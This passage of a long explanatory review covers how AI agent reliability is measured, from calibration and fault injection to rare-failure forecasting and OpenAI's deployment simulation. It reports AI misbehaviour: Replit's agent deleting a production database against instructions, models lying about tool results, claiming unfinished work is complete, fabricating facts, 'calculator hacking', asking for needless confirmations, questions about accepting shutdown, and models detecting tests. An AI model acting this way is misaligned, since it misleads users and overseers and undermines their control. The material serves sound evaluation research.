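The researchers also changed the format of the data without changing its content. For example, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber". Most models handled these changes almost perfectly. Real changes to databases and document layouts are often larger.

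### Confidence and severity

An agent that knows when it is likely to be wrong can pass the task to a person. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, since ordinary customers cannot inspect the probabilities inside a commercial model. To measure calibration, they sorted the N tasks into groups with similar confidence. If group i has nᵢ tasks, a success rate of yᵢ and an average confidence of cᵢ, then

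calibration = 1 − Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) × |yᵢ − cᵢ|.

Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and completes 45 of them, or 75%. On another 40 tasks it is 50% confident and completes 20. The gap between confidence and completion rate is 0.15 in the first group and zero in the second. The first group makes up 60% of the tasks, so calibration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.91.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still give confidence ratings that don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. This happens if it succeeds on 70% of its tasks and is 70% confident about every one. Discrimination is therefore measured separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. The overall predictability score is based on the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

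Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although every model remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination barely improved on GAIA and sometimes got worse. It generally rose on τ-bench, but for most models, sorting those tasks by confidence still worked no better than sorting them at random. A company that plans to have people review only the tasks an agent is unsure about should test that plan first.

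For safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules. On τ-bench these included changing a booking without the customer's consent, charging or refunding the wrong amount, and skipping an identity check. Violations of low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is one minus the risk as defined earlier:

safety = 1 − P(V) × E[S | V].

Suppose one agent commits low-severity violations in 2% of its tasks. Its risk is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Another commits high-severity violations in 0.5% of its tasks, so its risk is 0.005 × 1 = 0.005. Both have a safety score of 0.995, though one makes small billing mistakes and the other may expose a stranger's personal data. Averaging safety with the other three headings, such as consistency, would obscure the difference further. Rabanser and colleagues therefore average only those three for their overall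 reliability score and recommend treating safety as a hard limit.

Their weights still understate differences in severity. A high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas losing a customer database can cost thousands of times as much as charging a wrong baggage fee. Their separate counts for each severity level are more useful than the combined score. Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. However, five runs of each of the 26 tasks make only 130 runs, so a violation with a 0.5% chance per run has about an even chance of never appearing.

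Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely improved on GAIA.

### How engineers inject faults

Rewording tests how an agent responds to its users, while fault injection deliberately causes errors such as timeouts to test how it responds when its tools fail. Software engineers have used fault injection for decades, and Netflix developed it into chaos engineering, in which a company breaks parts of its own live service to find weaknesses before customers do. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), an early application of the idea to agents, found that none of six earlier agent benchmarks made full use of fault injection. Pan and colleagues class fault injection as accelerated testing, which stresses a product harder than normal use would so that its weaknesses appear sooner.

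The injector is usually a small program between the agent and its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses one on connections that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. The injector reads each request, decides whether to cause a fault, passes the request on, alters the reply if needed, and records what it did. Some faults change a few characters or words, while others leave the agent without a reply. The injector's random choices start from a fixed value, so testers can improve the agent and rerun the same schedule of faults.

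Testers often set a fault rate per step. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that long tasks then have more faults. If each call has a probability f of a fault, a task with n calls has at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At 10% per call, that is 27% for three calls and 65% for ten.

Rabanser and colleagues injected faults at a rate of 20%. Of these faults, 30% were timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% refusals because of too many requests, 15% network failures and 10% truncated, malformed or empty replies. As with rewording, they measured robustness by dividing accuracy with faults by accuracy without them. Most models scored close to 1, and the researchers found it counterintuitive that models could handle real technical failures but struggle with a rephrased question.

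The test was much milder than its 20% fault rate implies, which may resolve the puzzle. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the injector itself retries a failed call before the agent receives anything. It makes up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent meets a fault in 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of its calls. If the real code works the same way, 81% of tasks with ten calls contain no fault visible to the agent. An agent that gave up at the first fault would still score about 0.81 on ten-call tasks.

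Harsher tests produce larger losses. Tan and colleagues built AgentChaos (2026), which intercepts the language model's replies to an agent's software. It does this over HTTP, the web protocol that agents usually use to reach the model, so developers can test an agent without changing its code. It can replace a reply with a server error or a timeout, empty it, cut it off at 30% of its length, garble its characters or put it in the wrong format. Each fault can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or at random on 30% of calls.

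On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a system called MapCoder lost 46 to 49 percentage points on average, whichever of four language models it used. Each stage of MapCoder's pipeline builds on the output of the one before. Three other systems, whose agents debate, converse or improve successive drafts, lost 15 to 24 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that a system's architecture, rather than the model, determines its robustness. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* has a similar conclusion in its subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance".

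The evidence from AgentChaos supports a narrower conclusion. Tan and colleagues say that the systems rank in the same order with all four models, but in their figures only MapCoder's last place is constant. Among the other three systems, the debating system lost the most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. The architecture clearly matters a great deal, since MapCoder's pipeline came last with every model, but the model matters too.

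Truncated replies did more harm than crashes, because agents detect a crash and try again but can mistake a truncated reply for a complete one. Only 4.3% of truncation cases were correctly diagnosed afterwards, and developers tended to blame the model's ability instead.

### Silent wrong data

The most deceptive faults produce a reply that is complete and well formed but false. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) includes a product catalogue with such faults. The server reports success on every call but drops the last record, ignores one of the search conditions, or treats "and" as "or". With the last fault, an agent that asks how many products are both red and made of wool gets the number that are either red or made of wool. Ordinary code can catch some of these faults without having the right answer, for example by checking that adding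 a condition to a search never increases the number of results.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents detect faults. Kraishan ran six models on 24 tasks, including work with file systems, travel bookings and share trading, for a total of 1,920 runs. Each faulty run contained a single fault, after which the tools worked normally. The silent fault changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also recorded how often a run left the files, bookings and accounts in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

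| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent wrong data | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed nine in ten explicit errors, regardless of what the error required them to do next, but fewer than six in ten silent ones. They also reported problems in more than a quarter of the runs where the call had worked. The most likely explanation is that agents react to error messages and seldom compare a result with what they should expect.

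The last column shows why fault injection needs repeated runs. With the timeout, 40% of runs ended differently from a fault-free run, but two fault-free runs of the same task also ended differently 37% of the time, so only the missing tool clearly did damage. The silent fault may look harmless because this measure covers only the state of the files and accounts. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the customer, the customer is misinformed even though the account is unchanged.

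Some obvious remedies did not help. Kraishan added a line to the instructions of two Claude models asking them to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. The models detected 60.6% of silent faults without the line and 59.6% with it. Models that reason at length before acting did no better. In three matched pairs, they reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts and changed course 10.4 points more often, with no reliable difference in the final state. Three pairs are too few to establish whether reasoning helps, and the clearest difference came from one of them. Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable, but they did not inject plausible false data.

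Injecting faults can also test a fix. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that records the replies an agent receives from its real tools, then runs the agent again with one reply altered. The developer adds a fix and repeats the run with the same fault. On the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised the success rate after timeouts to 100%, from as low as 30%. When a tool returned out-of-date information, that agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever fix was used. Calling a tool again usually returns the same out-of-date answer, so a system needs another source to compare it with, or at least a date on the data.

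### Objections to the measurements

Rabanser and colleagues concede that two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do. The airline benchmark is especially small, with only 26 tasks, so a model that always fails a task it used to always complete loses nearly four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers present their framework as a starting point and call for benchmarks that can automatically generate new tasks, rename fields and inject faults.

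They also used only one harness for each benchmark and accept that another could change the results. MapCoder's losses suggest the change could be large. They plan to test widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but a company will still need to test the combination it runs. Pan and colleagues would require it to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model or tool changes.

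The use of an AI judge is harder to defend. GPT-4o is older than most of the models whose safety it rated, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that AI judging has its own reliability problems. They leave validation by people to future work. Kraishan did check his AI judge against a person, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When both had to decide whether an agent had ignored a problem, acknowledged it or explained it away, agreement was only 0.47. It rose to 0.69 when they only had to say whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Rating the severity of a violation is at least as subtle, so the safety scores need the same kind of check.

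A high consistency score is not always desirable. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm, for example, wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues say users can leave out or reweight any measurement that conflicts with their purpose. That is reasonable, but it means the overall score does not measure the same thing in every use.

They are less convincing when they argue that their metrics could have exposed several well-known failures before release, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They did not test Replit's agent, and neither of their benchmarks gives an agent access to a company's production database. A severity score would have revealed the risk only if someone had already built a test in which the agent could delete something valuable.

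Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement, against the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They say this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. For consistency, the strength of their argument depends on how accurate the models are. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy it can lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1, so measuring it adds a great deal. At 99% it must lie between 0.96 and 1, so measuring it adds little beyond the success rate. The severity of failures has no such link to accuracy, since an agent that completes 99% of its tasks may simply stop on the others or may delete a database.

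## How much testing a rare failure requires

An agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks will probably not do so in a test of a few hundred tasks. A test without failures is still evidence that failures are rare, and a simple formula can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is. Under this formula, testing for fairly common failures takes a few hundred runs, but testing for rare ones can take millions. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use smaller tests to estimate how often rare failures occur. Some safety engineers argue that no amount of testing can be enough for the worst failures.

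### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

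By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher, more than 95% of such n-trial tests would have produced at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications.

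After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, that bound allows up to 1,000 failures a day. A failure with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing in 3,000 runs, yet it would occur about 100 times a day in use. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes three million.

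Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight public sets of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. Most of the sets test whether a model gives harmful answers, but the calculation is the same for any failure. The table shows the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes with no failures.

| True failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
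|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur argues mainly against the view that such tests are close to worthless. Suppose a developer is testing whether an update has halved a failure rate of 1%. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the update halved the rate as if it left the rate unchanged, which is strong evidence that it worked. If the original rate was 0.1%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely, so the developer learns almost nothing from it.

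### What breaks the calculation

The prompts in a test may differ from those in real use. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that testers must draw tests at random from an accurate profile of how people will use the system. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and 0.06 with the real queries. This difference is expected because the sets are meant to imitate attackers, but passing them does not establish an upper limit on how often a system fails in ordinary use. Deployment simulation, in which a new model answers conversations from an earlier model's real use, reduces this difference.

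The runs may also not be independent. A test that repeats three tasks 1,000 times each has 3,000 runs but covers only three tasks. If a test has m variations of each task, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the runs are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 runs are worth about 1,580, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 530. By Kaur's count, a tester who adapts each prompt to the last answer has completed one trial by the end of the session, however many prompts it took.

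A clean test bounds only the rate of failures the grader can catch. If the grader catches 80% of failures, the bound on the true failure rate after 3,000 clean runs is 1 in 800. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of runs can bound how often it happens.

Finally, the system may change after the test, even if only through a repair. One failure in n runs raises the bound only from 3/n to about 4.7/n, but the developer will want to fix the failure, and nobody has yet run the fixed system. The repair may not be harmless. When Anthropic's engineers fixed a rounding problem, the fix exposed a deeper bug.

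### When to stop looking for new kinds of failure

Developers can fix or prepare for the kinds of failure they have seen, but a new kind could still occur. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when the chance of this is low enough to stop testing. Ordinary confidence bounds are valid for a test whose length is fixed in advance. If a tester recalculates such a bound after every run and stops as soon as it looks good, each check is another chance to stop when the bound is too low by luck. Li and colleagues' bound stays valid however often the tester checks it.

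The method works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level u. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(u − X),

where X is 1 if the run revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. As long as the true chance is at least u, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the money does reach $20, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance has fallen below u.

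With u = 10% and λ = 1, each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.1, so 32 in a row are enough, close to the 30 that the rule of three requires. A new kind of failure multiplies the money by 0.1, which cancels the gains from about 24 runs without one. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that the many new kinds of failure found early in testing do not permanently ruin the gambler.

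Testing real coding agents takes far more than 32 runs. Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions, whose failures an AI judge and a clustering program had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. That target is loose, since only about a fifth of the sessions might have contained a failure at all. Many kinds occurred only once or twice, so new ones kept turning up. Sorting the failures into broader categories would have let the test stop sooner.

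The method can account for an unreliable grader's errors if a trusted grader re-marks a random sample of its decisions. In the coding data, this reduced the number of trusted labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. This is worthwhile when running an agent costs less than having an expert read what it did.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test run that ends well may have come close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near-failures to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

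They first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sending the same prompt hundreds of times and counting how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is producing a specific piece of text, they can calculate p directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation.

They then convert each probability to a score,

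ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p and spreads out the small values. A probability of 0.01% scores −2.2, 1% scores −1.5 and 50% scores 0.4.

Next they take the ten highest scores. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods, suggests that for many kinds of data the highest scores lie close to a straight line,

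ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

and Jones and colleagues find the a and b that fit the ten points best. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they extend the line to the score that one prompt in n would exceed, then convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line passes through a score of −2.2 at one prompt in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000. The score rises by 0.7 with each tenfold increase in rarity, so the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 is −0.1. Converted to probabilities, these scores mean that the model fails about 1% of the time on the worst prompt in the test and should fail about 33% of the time on the worst of 100,000.

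Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

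These results come from Claude models of 2024 and mostly concern one kind of misuse, requests for dangerous information. In one experiment closer to malfunction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down, under many different system prompts. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that what a model picks from two options may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

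Later tests of extrapolation have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on 7,725 harmful requests, made by rewording 309 originals 25 times each. The split between test and forecast prompts was random, so most originals would have had versions in both groups, which makes forecasting easier. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

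The method works only if the highest scores keep following the line and the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum built a navigation task that violates the second condition. An agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. The 1,920 grids that represented real use had about three of these, but a test of 96 grids usually had none. A line fitted to scores from safe grids alone cannot predict what an agent will do among traps.

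Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 on the grids. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how well this would work on leading systems.

### Accelerated testing

Testers can also make failures happen more often. Pan and colleagues describe three forms of accelerated testing: running more tasks in the same time, using difficult or corrupted inputs, and worsening the operating conditions, for example with tool faults. Harder inputs and conditions raise the failure rate, so the measured rate no longer reflects real use. Testers can correct for this if they know how often each kind of input occurs in practice, by weighting each failure by P/Q, where P is the input's share of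 real use and Q is its share of the test.

Suppose 1% of real requests involve converting currencies, and a tester makes them half of 1,000 runs. If 50 of those 500 runs fail and every other run succeeds, the raw failure rate is 5%. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate in real use is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. An ordinary test of 1,000 runs would have produced about one failure, too few for a precise estimate.

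In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to ordinary mistakes in school mathematics. They made about 100,000 versions of each word problem by varying the names and numbers. The errors clustered heavily in certain versions. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model occurred when a fraction was 2/7. Another model, given a recipe with one cup of water, often unnecessarily converted the cup into 16 teaspoons.

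Their program starts by sampling all versions equally, records which values appear in the failures, samples those values more often, and repeats. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer runs than equal sampling for the same precision, though in another case the reduction was less than fourfold. It also distinguished models that look identical on a normal benchmark. On one problem, two models were both more than 99.9% accurate, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

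Kim and colleagues could list every value a problem might contain and how often each occurred, but nobody has such a list for what people ask a chatbot. The researchers also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure, where a better method would be most useful.

Testers can search in stages for failures that are too rare to find at the start. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves. The program keeps the prompts that produced the worst answers, searches near them for prompts that produce even worse ones, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and this could take as few as 200 runs. But the program assembles its prompts from another model's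 vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, judging by signals inside the model. It does not change the prompts. Developers can use the method more easily than customers, who usually cannot see those signals.

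Schwarzer and Niekum point out that causing severe failures on purpose can also be dangerous. A tester measuring how often an agent deletes a database should give it a disposable one.

### The limits of testing alone

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can never justify the confidence that the most dangerous systems need. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, they put its chance of running another n hours without one at about 50%. One way to get this figure is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the test, which gives a chance of (n + 1)/(2n + 1). Regulators expect a catastrophic failure in an airliner no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

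Airliners do meet the standard, because engineers also examine how the system works. If that examination leaves them 95% confident that the system has no faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more, according to a calculation that Bloomfield and Rushby cite. A new aircraft model needs perhaps 100,000 safe hours in its first year, when few copies are flying, and 10,000 hours of testing can support that expectation. The safe hours flown in the first year then support the expectation of safety in the second.

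A generative model offers no such starting point, because engineers cannot yet explain its behaviour in enough detail. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that trust should rest mainly on simpler layers around the model that check what it does and that engineers can fully understand. If an agent attempts a destructive action in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and a separate check misses 1 in 1,000 of those attempts, the action gets through once in a million tasks. Showing that each part fails no more than 1 in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, while showing a rate of 1 in a million by testing the whole system takes about three million.

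The multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently, and Pan and colleagues warn against assuming this for systems made of several agents. A check that reads the same wrong record as the agent may approve an action it should block. Layers also help less when the check needs AI. Software can easily refuse to delete a file, but a check that recognises bad medical advice must be nearly as capable as the model that gave it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such checks will need AI, with simpler checks around them where possible.

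Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is convincing for catastrophes, but most uses of generative AI do not need the safety record of an airliner. They say themselves that for systems of modest criticality, statistical tests and experience in use can make a plausible case, with some analysis to support the assumptions. Whether a system qualifies depends on how severe its failures would be. After 3,000 clean runs, a failure that costs $5 to fix adds at most half a cent to the expected cost of a task, and few companies would pay for more testing. If the failure destroys records worth $50,000, the expected loss under the same bound could be as high as $50 a task.

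Use also produces evidence much faster than testing does. A service with a million uses a day handles 3,000 real requests in under five minutes. But users bear the risk. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that relying on accumulated experience exposes early adopters to more danger than later users. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is acceptable if the estimated risk is tolerable at every stage, which again requires some reason for confidence before anyone uses the system. Experience counts as evidence only if someone notices the failures, including the silent ones.

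## Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's failures

Developers can use people's conversations with one model to test its successor, a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and how well it predicted the behaviour of several models in ChatGPT. The researchers work for OpenAI, so the company is assessing its own method, but they report the method's failures in unusual detail.

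### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The researchers take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, remove GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and have GPT-5.4 write a new answer. For example, if a user asked about train times after a long exchange about a holiday, GPT-5.4 receives the whole exchange and the question.

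An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any important ones, write instructions for an AI grader to identify each kind on the list, and freeze those instructions. If the grader then marks 20 of 100,000 answers as misstating what a tool returned, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is 20 per 100,000, which OpenAI can consider when deciding whether to release the model. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations to check how close each forecast was and whether the rate moved in the predicted direction. They also check whether the list missed any kind of misbehaviour.

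Prompts that people write by hand cover only the failures somebody thought of. A large random sample of real conversations also includes situations that nobody thought to test, so replaying more conversations is mostly what improves coverage, as long as the audit can detect new failures. The share of bad answers in such a sample also estimates how often a failure will happen in use, which difficult prompts cannot directly show. Real conversations also contain fewer of the cues that models use to detect a test.

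### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content the model should not produce, such as harassment or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

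The researchers compared the simulation with a test OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. That test covers only nine of the content categories. Across the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehavior in those categories rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the existing test did so in 7.

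Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had failed any of the prompts about extremism and the test could not show a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7, a much smaller lead. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

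Before a release, a developer sees only the predicted changes, so it also matters how often rates move in the predicted direction when the predicted change is large. In the same data, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least 1.5-fold, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 cases. The other two were predicted falls for GPT-5.2. This makes the simulation a useful warning system, though 12 predictions are not many.

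OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures the error in a forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. The median error was 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, for example, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error of 1.5. Forecast and actual rates were also strongly correlated, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is limited evidence of accuracy, because some of the behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that got the common ones roughly right would score well.

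### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, and it did not. They scored each forecast by how probable it had made the observed number of cases. For a rare behaviour with forecast rate p and actual rate r, the penalty is approximately

p − r ln p,

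which is smallest when p equals r. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The table shows some of the forecasts, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
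| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common behaviours have the most influence on this kind of score. The simulation did worse on average than the no-change forecast, but it would have done better if fabricated facts had been excluded. Excluding lying about tools, which the simulation predicted far better, would have widened the gap in the no-change forecast's favour. Because the result depends on one category out of 20, it does not settle which method is better, but it gives no support to the claim that the simulation is.

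The no-change forecast was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation had the smaller error in only 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed less than 1.5-fold, compared with 8 of the 11 where it changed more. Williams and colleagues emphasise the second result, but a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in the categories that changed most.

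Williams and colleagues registered their original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release they improved the simulation, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published figures come from these later forecasts. The original forecasts did not beat either the no-change forecast or the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin.

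The revised forecasts did beat the difficult prompts, but the researchers then found two mistakes, each of which had made a rival forecast look worse than it was. After they corrected the mistakes, the lead over the difficult prompts was barely significant (p = 0.047), and they say this result should not count as confirmation.

The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The answer may be correct, but the model misleads the user about its source. The simulation predicted that the behaviour would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

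Calculator hacking is also the only example of the audit finding a new kind of failure. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when the researchers later simulated that model's release. Running the audit before the release would therefore have alerted OpenAI to it. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one fairly common behaviour found in hindsight.

### Separating the environment from the conversations

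A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people talk to the new model differently. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these causes by having it answer its own users' conversations again. Let A be the rate of a behaviour when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2, B the rate when it answers conversations from GPT-5.4, and R the rate in real use. Then

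A/R = (A/B) × (B/R).

The model and the environment are the same in A and B, so A/B measures the effect of changed conversations. The model and the mix of conversations are the same in B and R, so B/R measures the effect of the environment. The forecast can be right by luck if the two errors cancel, for example when changed conversations double it and the environment halves it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight of that error. The researchers suspect this happened mainly because they generated the simulated answers with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. Anthropic's three bugs of 2025 had already shown how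 much serving software can change a model's output.

Williams and colleagues regard this as good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. That seems right for these four models, but they all belong to one series and people used them in similar ways. The researchers warn that the results are not evidence about a model with substantially new abilities, which would attract requests that the old conversations don't contain.

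Rates also change while a model is in use. For a typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now suspect that using only the most recent ones would have improved the forecasts.

### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

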